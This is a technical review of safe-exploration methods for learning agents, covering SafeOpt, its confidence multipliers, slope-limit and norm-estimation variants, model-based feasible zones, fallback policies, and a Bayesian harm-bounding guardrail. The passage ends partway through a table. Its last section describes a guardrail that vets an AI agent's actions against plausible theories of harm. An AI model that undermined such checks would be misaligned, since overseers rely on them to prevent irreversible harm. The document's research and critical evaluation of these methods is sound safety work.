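SafeOpt chooses the next trial from two kinds of candidate within the safe set. Possible maximizers are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so they might be the best. Possible expanders are settings where a good result could certify a new setting as safe. SafeOpt picks the candidate with the widest interval, which here is 1.4. Suppose the trial returns 0.9. The standard deviation at 1.4 falls to 0.097, β rises slightly to 5.4, and the lower bound there becomes 0.38. Setting 1.7 is only 0.3 away from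 1.4, and 0.38 − 0.3 = 0.08, so the agent may now try it.

The expanders matter because settings at the edge of the safe set often have low scores. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the setting with the highest upper bound inside the same safe set. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes didn't sample the edge and got stuck at a local optimum.

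Setting 4.0 will probably stay out of reach even if it is the best of the four. It is 2.3 away from 1.7, so the agent would need a lower bound of at least 2.3 at 1.7 to certify 4.0. SafeOpt's optimality guarantee therefore covers only actions that the agent can reach through a chain of certified ones. If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ every trial in the run is safe, and after enough trials the agent finds an action within a chosen margin of the best reachable one. The designer chooses δ, the allowed chance of failure.

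If SafeOpt wrongly certifies a point as safe, that point stays in the safe set. The algorithm intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so lower bounds never fall and the safe set never shrinks.

### Every setting and every trial at once

The guarantee requires every interval, at every setting and after every trial, to contain the true function's value. This is much harder than 95% coverage at each setting. If 100 independent intervals each contain the true value with 95% probability, the probability that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To raise that probability to 95%, each interval would need about 99.95% coverage. For a normal distribution, this means extending each interval about 3.5 standard deviations either way instead of 2.

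Neighbouring settings are not independent, so the real loss is smaller than this. But the agent certifies settings because their lower bounds are high, so bounds that are too high are more likely to lead to a trial. A model whose intervals are right 95% of the time on average could be wrong far more often at the settings that the agent newly certifies. Papers on safe exploration call their bounds "well calibrated" when they hold everywhere at once, which is stronger than calibration in the usual sense.

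The model's standard deviation describes a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt's guarantee instead applies to one fixed function, with only the measurement noise treated as random, so it has to hold even if that function is unusual under the model.

### What goes into β

The value of β has to cover all of this. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a bound from an earlier doctoral thesis. For noise variances like the one in the example, it amounts to

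β = B + (R / √λ) × √(2 (I + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function f. The norm measures how large and how wiggly f is relative to the covariance function k. If f is a sum of bumps shaped like k, with heights α₁, α₂, … and centres x₁, x₂, …, its squared norm is the sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. A single bump of height 1.3 has a norm of 1.3, and a function with many sharp ups and downs has a much larger one. Even without noise, f could differ from the prediction by up to B standard deviations.

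The second term accounts for the noise. R limits how large the noise tends to be, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the model. I is the information, in nats, that the trials so far have provided about the function, and it increases with each trial. In the robot example, R is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so R/√λ is 1. One trial provides 2.3 nats, and the logarithm is 4.6 for δ = 1%, so the second term is √(2 × (2.3 + 4.6)), or 3.7. If the engineer knows that the norm is at most 1.3, β is 1.3 + 3.7 = 5.0, the value used above.

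Sui and colleagues had only an older formula for the multiplier, the square root of 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ), where B limits the squared norm, t is the trial number, and γ is the most information that t trials could provide. For the first trial in the robot example, this formula puts the bounds about 260 standard deviations from the estimate. The lower bound at the setting just tested would be about −25, so the agent could not certify any setting as safe.

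### What happened when researchers replaced β

Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the value of β from the proof. The implementations they found used a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They infer that the original experiments did the same. In the robot example, β = 2 raises the lower bound at setting 1.0 to 0.80, which certifies setting 1.7 without the intermediate trial at 1.4.

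To test whether the substitution causes harm in practice, the team generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula requires a β above 10. They first tested the intervals alone by fitting a Gaussian process to 100 noisy measurements and checking whether the function stayed inside the interval everywhere. With β = 2, the function left the interval in 27% of cases on average, and this rate varied greatly between functions.

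They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The table also includes their own method, which relies on the slope limit L for safety. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value lies above the safety threshold, as a share of what the best setting would achieve.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
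|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved β, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved β, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved β, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The paper reports that with β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe on the worst function, while the average was about one run in 25. The worst case is the relevant figure for a method meant to guarantee safety on any function within its assumptions, because an operator tunes one machine and does not know in advance whether its function is benign. Even with the correct formula, 13% of runs on the worst function were unsafe when the norm was set to 2.5 instead of the correct 10 and δ was set to 1%. Violations also occurred in a separate test in which the assumed length scale was four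 times too long.

The table also shows the opposite failure. With the correct norm, SafeOpt never violated the threshold but failed to get started in 30% of runs, and doubling the assumed norm raised that share to 68%. In the robot example, a β of 11 would put the lower bound at the tested setting at −0.10. The agent would then have to repeat the same trial until the interval narrowed, and with a larger β it might use up its whole budget on that setting. Engineers therefore can't protect themselves by assuming a huge norm, which makes their choice of β = 2 understandable.

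There is also no good way to find the right norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly intuition can fail, using a system whose state is multiplied by *a* at every step. The state slowly settles down at *a* = 0.9999 but grows without limit at *a* = 1.0001. Because such a small change in *a* has such a large effect, the function is roughest at the edge of the unsafe region, where the agent has no data.

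### Relying on a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a known slope limit L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it certifies x′ if

y − E − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, so the value at x′ is at least y − E minus L times the distance between x and x′. If E and L are both correct bounds, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified setting to try, so a poor choice of β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

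The zero violations in the table are expected, because the team calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The experiment also shows that LoSBO explored well, although there is no proof that it will. The difficulty is now finding L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and engineers can at least interpret a slope limit. Tokmak and colleagues reply that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. The agent can't simply measure L, because it would first need to know which measurements are safe. In the example of the growing system, a correct slope limit would also be enormous, so the agent could take only tiny steps.

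### Learning the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the search. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses the average plus a safety margin as B. This is a valid limit with high probability if the average norm of such random functions is at least as large as the true norm. Nobody can check this condition for an unknown function.

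The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues instead assumes that the true norm is one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If that is right, a value near the top of 1,000 random norms is very likely to exceed the true one. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, so a rough region elsewhere need not slow down the search.

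In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. On a function with a true norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt made unsafe trials on the same function when given a norm of 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when given a norm of 25. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a violation.

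These results are encouraging, but the test with 200 functions was easy. The researchers built the functions in much the same way as the random functions that the method uses for comparison, and they took measurements from the whole range of settings, including parts that a safe agent would have to avoid. They acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. With the settings in their experiments, the method guarantees only about an 89% probability that a whole run is safe, and that guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence.

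### Bounding the noise

The usual formula for β also assumes that very large measurement errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Sensors such as radar can break this assumption, and the noise may depend on the setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, draw samples from the noise distribution before each trial and use the largest one as a limit. In their setup, the first trial needs 71 samples. The engineer must be able to sample from the noise distribution, and the method still assumes that the norm is known.

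In the researchers' main example, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting. Standard bounds led to an unsafe trial, and the new ones did not. But the researchers had given the standard method a noise level thousands of times smaller than the real noise over most of the range, so the comparison mainly shows that a wrong noise level is dangerous. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

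The proof also seems to have a gap. The paper claims a 90% probability that the whole run is safe, but its argument limits the chance of underestimating the noise to 10% in each trial separately, and ten independent limits of that kind all hold only 35% of the time. One underestimate need not make the intervals wrong, because they depend on the combined noise over all trials, but the proof has to account for such underestimates to support the 90% claim.

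### Allowing a set rate of violations

All these methods are designed to avoid every violation, which requires some assumption about the unknown function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) removes the need for that assumption by allowing some violations. Its algorithm guarantees, for any function, that the share of unsafe trials in a run stays at or below a chosen rate α, which can be small but not zero.

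The algorithm adapts conformal prediction to a sequence of trials by adjusting β after each one. It keeps a running score of excess violations. With a target violation rate of 1% and an update rate of 1, an unsafe trial adds about 0.99 to the score and a safe trial subtracts about 0.01. The score determines β through the normal distribution. A score of 0 gives β = 0, so the agent relies on the predicted value with no margin, while a score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At a score of 1, β is infinite, and only the starting actions are available until the score falls.

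The guarantee still depends on a safe starting set and on accurate feedback about which trials were unsafe. If the feedback is noisy, the designer must know how large the noise can be, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The guarantee is also very different from SafeOpt's. With δ = 1%, SafeOpt gives each run at least a 99% chance of having no violations, whereas with α = 1%, every run of 1,000 trials may contain ten. The algorithm treats all violations equally, so a score just below the threshold changes β as much as a destroyed machine does. It also becomes more conservative only after a violation. This is reasonable for film recommendations, where a violation is a film that the user dislikes, but not for a setting that could kill a patient.

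In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) extend the method to medicine, where a new treatment should not be much worse than the standard one. Their example is a trial of a blood pressure drug that is allowed to break this rule for 1% of patients. A doctor who gives a patient the new drug never sees how that patient would have done on the old one, so the method uses data from past patients to calculate an upper bound on that outcome. Because this bound will sometimes be wrong, the method uses a target violation rate slightly below the permitted one. The past patients must also resemble the new ones. If they are younger on average, the method has to give more weight to the older ones among them, and the guarantee then depends on those weights being correct.

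### Current practice in robotics

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization on real hardware. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, industrial drives and walking robots, and one team has applied the slope-limit method to a car's steering. Most practical applications of safe optimization still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. Two of the researchers who criticized this practice in 2024 co-wrote the review, which nevertheless grants that such constants can produce usefully cautious behaviour.

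The hardware results show that a cautious search with β = 2 can work, but they don't show how often it would fail on a new machine. A few dozen trials without a failure can't establish a failure rate below 1%. One of the reviewed studies reported safety violations and attributed them to wrong settings of the Gaussian process. Many teams now fix these settings before the search begins, although Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them when the function is truly unknown.

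The review also separates problems that need SafeOpt from those that don't. SafeOpt isn't needed when only the final setting has to be safe, or when a crash merely ends an experiment early and the agent can learn from it where not to go. Fiedler and colleagues make the same point about robots that survive their falls, since allowing a few falls lets the agent explore more boldly and find better settings.

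## How agents explore safely with a learned model of the world

SafeOpt assumes that every trial starts afresh. A robot or vehicle on a longer task usually can't start afresh, because each action changes its state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. Suppose a car drives along a track that ends at position 20. At each step it moves forward by its current speed, and the driver can then change the speed by at most 2. From position 8 at a speed of 6, full braking takes the car to 14, 18 and 20, where it stops. From position 9 at the same speed, full braking takes it to 15, 19 and 21. The car stays on the track until the last of these moves, but no action from position 9 at that speed can prevent the crash.

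An agent that checks only whether its next state is safe will therefore notice some dangers too late. To look further ahead, it needs a model of the dynamics, which predicts the state that each action leads to. The difficulty is that a prediction for the second step has to start from the prediction for the first, so errors can build up. If the model is wrong by at most e at each step, and the system can magnify the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step, the error after T steps is at most

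e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With e = 0.1 and L = 1.5, the limit is about 0.5 after three steps and 11 after ten.

### Planning with a set of possible next states

Yang, Zheng and Li work with a model that gives a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), f(x, u) is the true next state after action u in state x, and f̂(x, u) is the model's set. The model is valid if

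f(x, u) ∈ f̂(x, u) for every state x and action u.

The sets carry no probabilities, because a strict safety constraint has to hold even when something unlikely happens.

Suppose a robot is 3 metres along a 10-metre platform and plans to roll forward three times. The model predicts that each roll will move it either 1 or 2 metres.

| After | Possible positions (metres) |
|---|---|
| First roll | 4, 5 |
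| Second roll | 5, 6, 7 |
| Third roll | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

All eight possible paths stay on the platform, so the plan is safe if the sets are valid. After the first roll, the real robot must be at 4 or 5. The second row covers every next position from both, so it must contain the robot's real position after the second roll. The same reasoning works for any number of steps, and it doesn't require knowing which path the robot will take.

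Suppose that a wet patch at 7 metres makes the robot slide 3 metres. If the first two rolls each cover 2 metres, the robot reaches 7 metres, slides to 10 and falls. The model is right at four of the five positions from which the robot might roll, but the one missing outcome makes the plan unsafe. As with SafeOpt's intervals, a 95% chance that each set is valid is not enough, because the chance that all three sets on the robot's path are valid could be as low as 85%.

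A plan must also end in a state from which the agent can continue safely. Yang and colleagues therefore define a feasible zone, a set of state–action pairs in which every state meets the safety constraint and every next state possible under the model also has an action in the zone. An agent that stays inside the zone always has another safe action. For the car, the zone can include full braking from position 8 at a speed of 6, but no action from position 9 at that speed.

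To find the largest such zone, the method calculates how many steps N would pass before a violation if the worst allowed next state always occurred and the agent always chose its best response. It stores the result as G = γ^N, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a value of 0 means that a violation never happens. These values satisfy

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ max min G(x′, u′),

where c(x) is 1 if x already violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over the next states x′ in the model's set, and the minimum is over the agent's next action u′. For the car at position 9, N is 3 even with full braking and an exact model, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.73. Adding a possible next state can only raise the maximum, which is why a less certain model gives a smaller zone.

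### How the safe zone and the model improve each other

The agent can collect data only inside its feasible zone, but to enlarge the zone it needs a better model of what happens outside. Yang and colleagues show that this requires an assumption about continuity. They use a Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt does, to limit how much the next state can differ between similar state–action pairs. If the constant is 1.73 and the agent has observed where one pair leads, a pair one unit away cannot lead more than 1.73 units from that result. The model can drop any candidate next state farther away. Having fewer candidates allows a larger zone, which gives the agent more data, and the process repeats until neither the model nor the zone can improve. As with SafeOpt, some safe states may remain out of reach.

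In three small simulations, the agent never violated the constraint. It found all of the largest possible zone in a version of the car problem, 52% of it for a pendulum, and 96% for a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. The absence of violations was expected, because the researchers had built the initial sets around the true next states, which made the sets valid from the start. The experiments mainly test how far the agent can explore, not whether a model learned from data would produce valid sets.

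How much of the zone the agent found depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant. The true value for the car problem is 1.73. The agent found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1% of it with 2.00. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. This is risky in practice because an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and is under pressure to keep lowering the estimate to get the agent moving.

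According to the paper, a set doesn't have to contain the true outcome if it contains one at least as dangerous. The robot's model could safely omit the slide to 10 metres if it included a slide to 11. This makes the requirement less strict, but checking it still requires knowing the true outcome. The method also has to go through every state–action pair on a grid, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs.

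### Exploring when only the terrain is unknown

A planetary rover may know how its wheels will move it but not which ground is too steep. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) study this easier case in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, has an exact model of which state each action leads to, so prediction errors can't build up along a path. It only has to learn how safe and how rewarding each state is.

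The algorithm estimates a state's safety by averaging noisy measurements taken within a distance λ of it. Its error bound has the form

L λ + (a term for measurement noise).

The first part of the bound accounts for how much safety might vary among the places being averaged, and more data cannot reduce it. With the paper's settings for its artificial 400-cell grid, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08. With a probability of at least 95%, all the bounds hold simultaneously at every state and time step.

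CoLSAFE-MDP certifies new states using SafeOpt's rule, with the same Lipschitz constant L, and adds two conditions that matter only when actions change the state. The agent must be able to reach the new state from its current safe set and get back through states it has certified. A flat ledge at the bottom of a steep slope would fail the second condition.

The agent first explores by repeatedly traveling to a state on the edge of its safe set where its estimate is most uncertain and taking a measurement there. Once the uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe set, the agent starts to pursue reward inside it. If the assumptions hold, the probability that it visits only safe states in both phases is at least 95%.

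Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, about a sixth of which was steeper than the limit of 29 degrees. It made no unsafe visits, while an earlier method that used Gaussian processes made one, a difference too small to show that the new method is safer. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method, which could matter on a rover with a small processor. The team also reused the Lipschitz constant from its artificial grids without showing that it holds for the Martian terrain. They report 1,979 certified safe states against 674 for the earlier method, but a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

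### Falling back on a safe policy

A method that lists every state on a grid can't control a robot with many joints or a camera. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), uses neural networks instead. It also uses an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is safe but performs poorly, which might come from a simulator or old data. SOOPER lets a new policy act for as long as the existing one could still take over without exceeding a safety budget.

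Before each action, SOOPER adds up three amounts: the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy, and a penalty for uncertainty along that predicted path. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes control. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts 3 more. If the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over, even though the predicted cost is the same. Because the penalty covers the whole predicted path, it accounts for errors that build up over several steps.

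When the agent trains the new policy inside the learned model, it instead gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to gather useful data. A simulated run ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more reward without it.

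In the proof, the uncertainty at each step has the weight

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) β/σ,

where C is at least the largest possible cost per step, γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count less, n is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the random noise, and β sets the width of the model's confidence bounds. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 5,900. The total discounted cost can't exceed 100 in this example, but a total uncertainty of only 0.02 along the path would add a penalty of 119. The safe policy would then almost never give up control. SafeOpt has the same problem with β. Wendl and colleagues treat the weight as an adjustable setting in their experiments.

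The proof also assumes that the true dynamics stay inside the model's confidence bounds throughout learning, and that the norm of these dynamics has a known upper limit, as in the proofs for SafeOpt. It requires the safe policy to meet the budget under every model the agent considers plausible at the start. The experiments instead estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks, which can be small even where the networks are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the system the team tested.

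On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on every task. In simulation, it also stayed within budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The team also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its budget throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the original policy.

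However, the budget limits the expected total cost, not the cost of each run. If nine runs out of ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 90, the average is 9, which is within a budget of 10. For the race car, the cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so the constraint allowed some gentle collisions. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work. An operator who can't accept even one serious crash would need such a limit.

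### Reducing needless caution

Some agents learn to predict cost directly, without predicting the next state. They use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the total future cost of an action. Designers often raise these estimates in case the network has underestimated the danger. But if the estimates rise everywhere, dangerous and harmless actions start to look alike, and the agent can't tell how to become safer.

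*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which adds most of its extra caution where its predictions are uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how strongly an example would change the network's parameters, and doubles the extra caution if the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, it also moves the predicted cost towards that of similar examples with low uncertainty.

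The table gives the average results on CarButton2, in which a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Critic with caution everywhere | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 7.69 | 6.32 |

The new critic earned more reward than the one with caution everywhere, at about the same cost, which supports the claim that some of the caution was needless. But the reduction in violations of about 40% that the paper highlights is relative to an agent with no safety constraint. The ordinary critic had a lower cost than the new one on this task, and the new critic had the lowest cost on only three of the six tasks. Its average cost on CarButton2 was above 5, which appears to be the task's limit. The method can improve the balance between reward and cost, but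 it does not guarantee that an agent stays inside a safe set.

### Experiments that changed the uncertainty estimate

Because a method can do well for many reasons, changing only its uncertainty estimate shows how much the estimate contributes better than the method's overall results do. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by adding a recalibration step to existing agents. The step compares the model's predicted probabilities with outcomes in held-out data. If outcomes fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile only 70% of the time, the step relabels that value as the 70th percentile.

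One test used sales records for 100 products from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Each day the agent ordered perishable goods, and it lost a point for every item that spoiled or that a customer wanted but couldn't buy. Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%), from 20,506 to 16,793. On a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent needed about half as many samples as the previous best method. In another set of tests, recalibration helped on real datasets, which the agent's simple model didn't fit well, but made no difference on artificial data that met the model's assumptions.

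These experiments measured only reward and learning speed. Malik and colleagues suggest that recalibration would also make agents safer, because an agent with overconfident predictions is more likely to enter a failure state, but they did not test this. Their supermarket results show why reward and safety need separate tests. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 17,358 items to 9,327 but increased spoilage from 3,148 to 7,466. The overall result was better under the chosen reward, but if the safety constraint had been a limit on spoilage, the recalibrated agent would have violated it more.

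In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't try anything new. An agent that practises inside a model learned from this data tends to find states where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method that discourages this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. In its experiments, penalties based on either the predicted noise or the disagreement among an ensemble of models worked much better than no penalty.

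*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such penalties are large where the model is wrong. The table shows the rank correlation between each of four penalties and the model's true error on a simulated running robot. A value of 1 would mean the penalty ranks the errors perfectly.

| Penalty | On data from other policies | On states reached by exploiting the model |
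|---|---|---|
| Spread of the ensemble's predictions | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Largest predicted noise, as in *MOPO* | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Variation in log-likelihood across the ensemble | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Difference between one member and the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Even the best penalty was less accurate in the states that the agent reached by exploiting the model, where accuracy matters most. On a second robot, a hopping one, the best penalty's correlation was 0.79 in both tests. The penalties could also be small far from the training data, sometimes rightly, because the model still predicted those states accurately. Lu and colleagues also found that errors did not always build up along a path. Often the errors spiked suddenly and the predictions then recovered, so the growth formula at the start of this section describes a worst case.

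After the team tuned the penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of the simulated runs, the average score on 12 tasks rose to 65.2, compared with 34.2 for *MOPO*. All four settings changed together, so the gain can't be credited to a better uncertainty estimate alone. The tuning also relied on agents' scores in the real task, which someone using offline learning to avoid unsafe trials could not obtain. Like *MOPO*, the study measured only reward.

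Wendl and colleagues measured how safety changed when they varied only the weight on the uncertainty penalty, using a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range. Raising the weight made the agent stay within the range more reliably but reduced its performance. This is direct evidence that accounting for uncertainty can make exploration safer. However, the experiment varied how strongly the agent reacted to the uncertainty estimate, not how accurate the estimate was, and a large enough weight can partly make up for a poor estimate.

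The experiment by Bethell and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a better estimate makes an agent safer. They removed only the step that corrects the critic's predictions for its most uncertain examples. Without it, the average cost was higher on all six tasks, rising from 6.32 to 8.02 on CarButton2 and from 6.01 to 6.37 on the easier CarButton1. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation in the results, whose standard deviation was above 2 on both CarButton tasks. The step corrects predictions of cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether the uncertainty scores became more accurate.

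## How to bound the risk of harm that cannot be undone

Learning by trial works when the learner can recover from a bad choice. A robot that drops a cup can try a different grip next time, but a car that kills a pedestrian can't undo the death by driving well afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trying one doesn't help, because either choice is final. To do better than chance, the agent needs another source of knowledge, such as prior beliefs about the world or a mentor it can ask.

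### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent meeting a common standard for learning, asymptotic optimality, will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it no longer has any way to destroy itself. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. This is a weak standard, since an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as it can in the pit. The theorem assumes only that the true environment never offers near-perfect reward forever.

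Suppose an agent jumps off a cliff ten times and then never again. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, an eleventh jump would bring perfect reward forever. The agent would behave the same way there and miss that reward. To be optimal in every environment, it has to keep jumping. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is about 0.7%.

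An agent that weighs probabilities can decide to stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a familiar action yields a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an alternative might someday start to yield 1. After a failed test at step 100, the agent estimates a less than 1% chance that the alternative will ever yield 1, so another test is not worth the lost reward. But this agent stops because it expects testing to reduce its total reward, and it would still take a small risk of destruction if the expected reward were high enough.

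### A danger that few theories predict

Averaging can also hide a danger. Suppose 200 theories fit the data equally well, and an action is harmless under 199 of them but certain to cause harm under the last. The average chance of harm is 0.5%, so an agent with the earlier payoffs of +1 and −99 would act, even though harm is certain if the last theory is true.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overlook a danger that only the correct member foresees. The highest risk any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk, so a cautious committee could choose to act only when even its most worried member considers the action safe enough.

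If each of the 200 theories has an equal chance of being true, the average prediction of 0.5% is the right probability of disaster, and someone willing to accept that risk could act on it. The highest prediction is an upper limit on the risk in the actual world, whichever theory is true. This is more useful when the weights on the theories are partly guesswork.

Real theories are not all equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by the evidence. A theory τ is a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise. It starts with a prior weight P(τ), and after data D its posterior weight is

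P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

A theory τ gains weight if it gave the observed data D a higher probability than competing theories did. Each theory predicts a harm variable H, which is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. A guardrail rejects any action the agent proposes in a context x if a sufficiently plausible theory puts P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) above a threshold C.

### The bound for independent data

The simplest case is one in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory τ* has some prior weight and all the theories make different predictions, its posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data,

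P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

The product of weight and predicted harm is at least as large for τ̃ as for the true theory. Once the true theory has the most weight, replacing τ̃'s weight with the true theory's cannot lower τ̃'s product. Both products then use the same weight, so τ̃ must predict at least as much harm as the true theory.

The theorem doesn't show how much data is enough. Suppose the true theory still has a weight of only 1% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, while a rival has a weight of 99% and predicts a 1% chance. Multiplying each theory's weight by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.005 for the true theory and 0.0099 for the rival. The guardrail uses the theory with the larger product, so it relies on the rival and underestimates the risk by a factor of 50.

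### Why the true theory rarely loses most of its weight

An agent's data are usually not independent, because its past observations affect what it does and therefore what it sees next. In that case the true theory may never dominate. But it is unlikely to lose most of its weight, which is enough to bound the risk of harm.

Suppose two theories about a fair coin have equal prior weight. The true theory gives heads a 50% chance, and its rival gives heads 90%. After one toss, the true theory's weight is 0.357 if the coin lands heads and 0.833 if it lands tails. The value of 1 divided by that weight starts at 2 and becomes 2.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, so its average is still 2. The same calculation shows that, for any set of theories and any data, this value never rises on average under the true theory.

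By a result called Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. (Otherwise an investor could make an expected profit by buying it and selling once it had multiplied by k.) So the true theory has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior weight. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

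P(τ* | D) ≥ δ P(τ*) at every step.

The weak harm bound follows directly. With the same probability, at every step and for every possible action,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ of [P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)] / (δ P(τ*)).

If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.01 and the operator allows a 10% chance that the bound fails, the denominator is 0.001, so the guardrail must multiply the largest posterior-weighted harm by 1,000. To certify a risk below 1%, every theory's posterior-weighted harm must be below 0.00001, which means a theory that predicts certain harm would need a posterior weight below 0.001%.

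Bengio and colleagues also prove a stronger bound, which uses the weights only to decide which theories are plausible. The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the kept theories include the true one at every step. The highest risk any of them predicts is then a valid bound. Here is an example with α = 0.0009.

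| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
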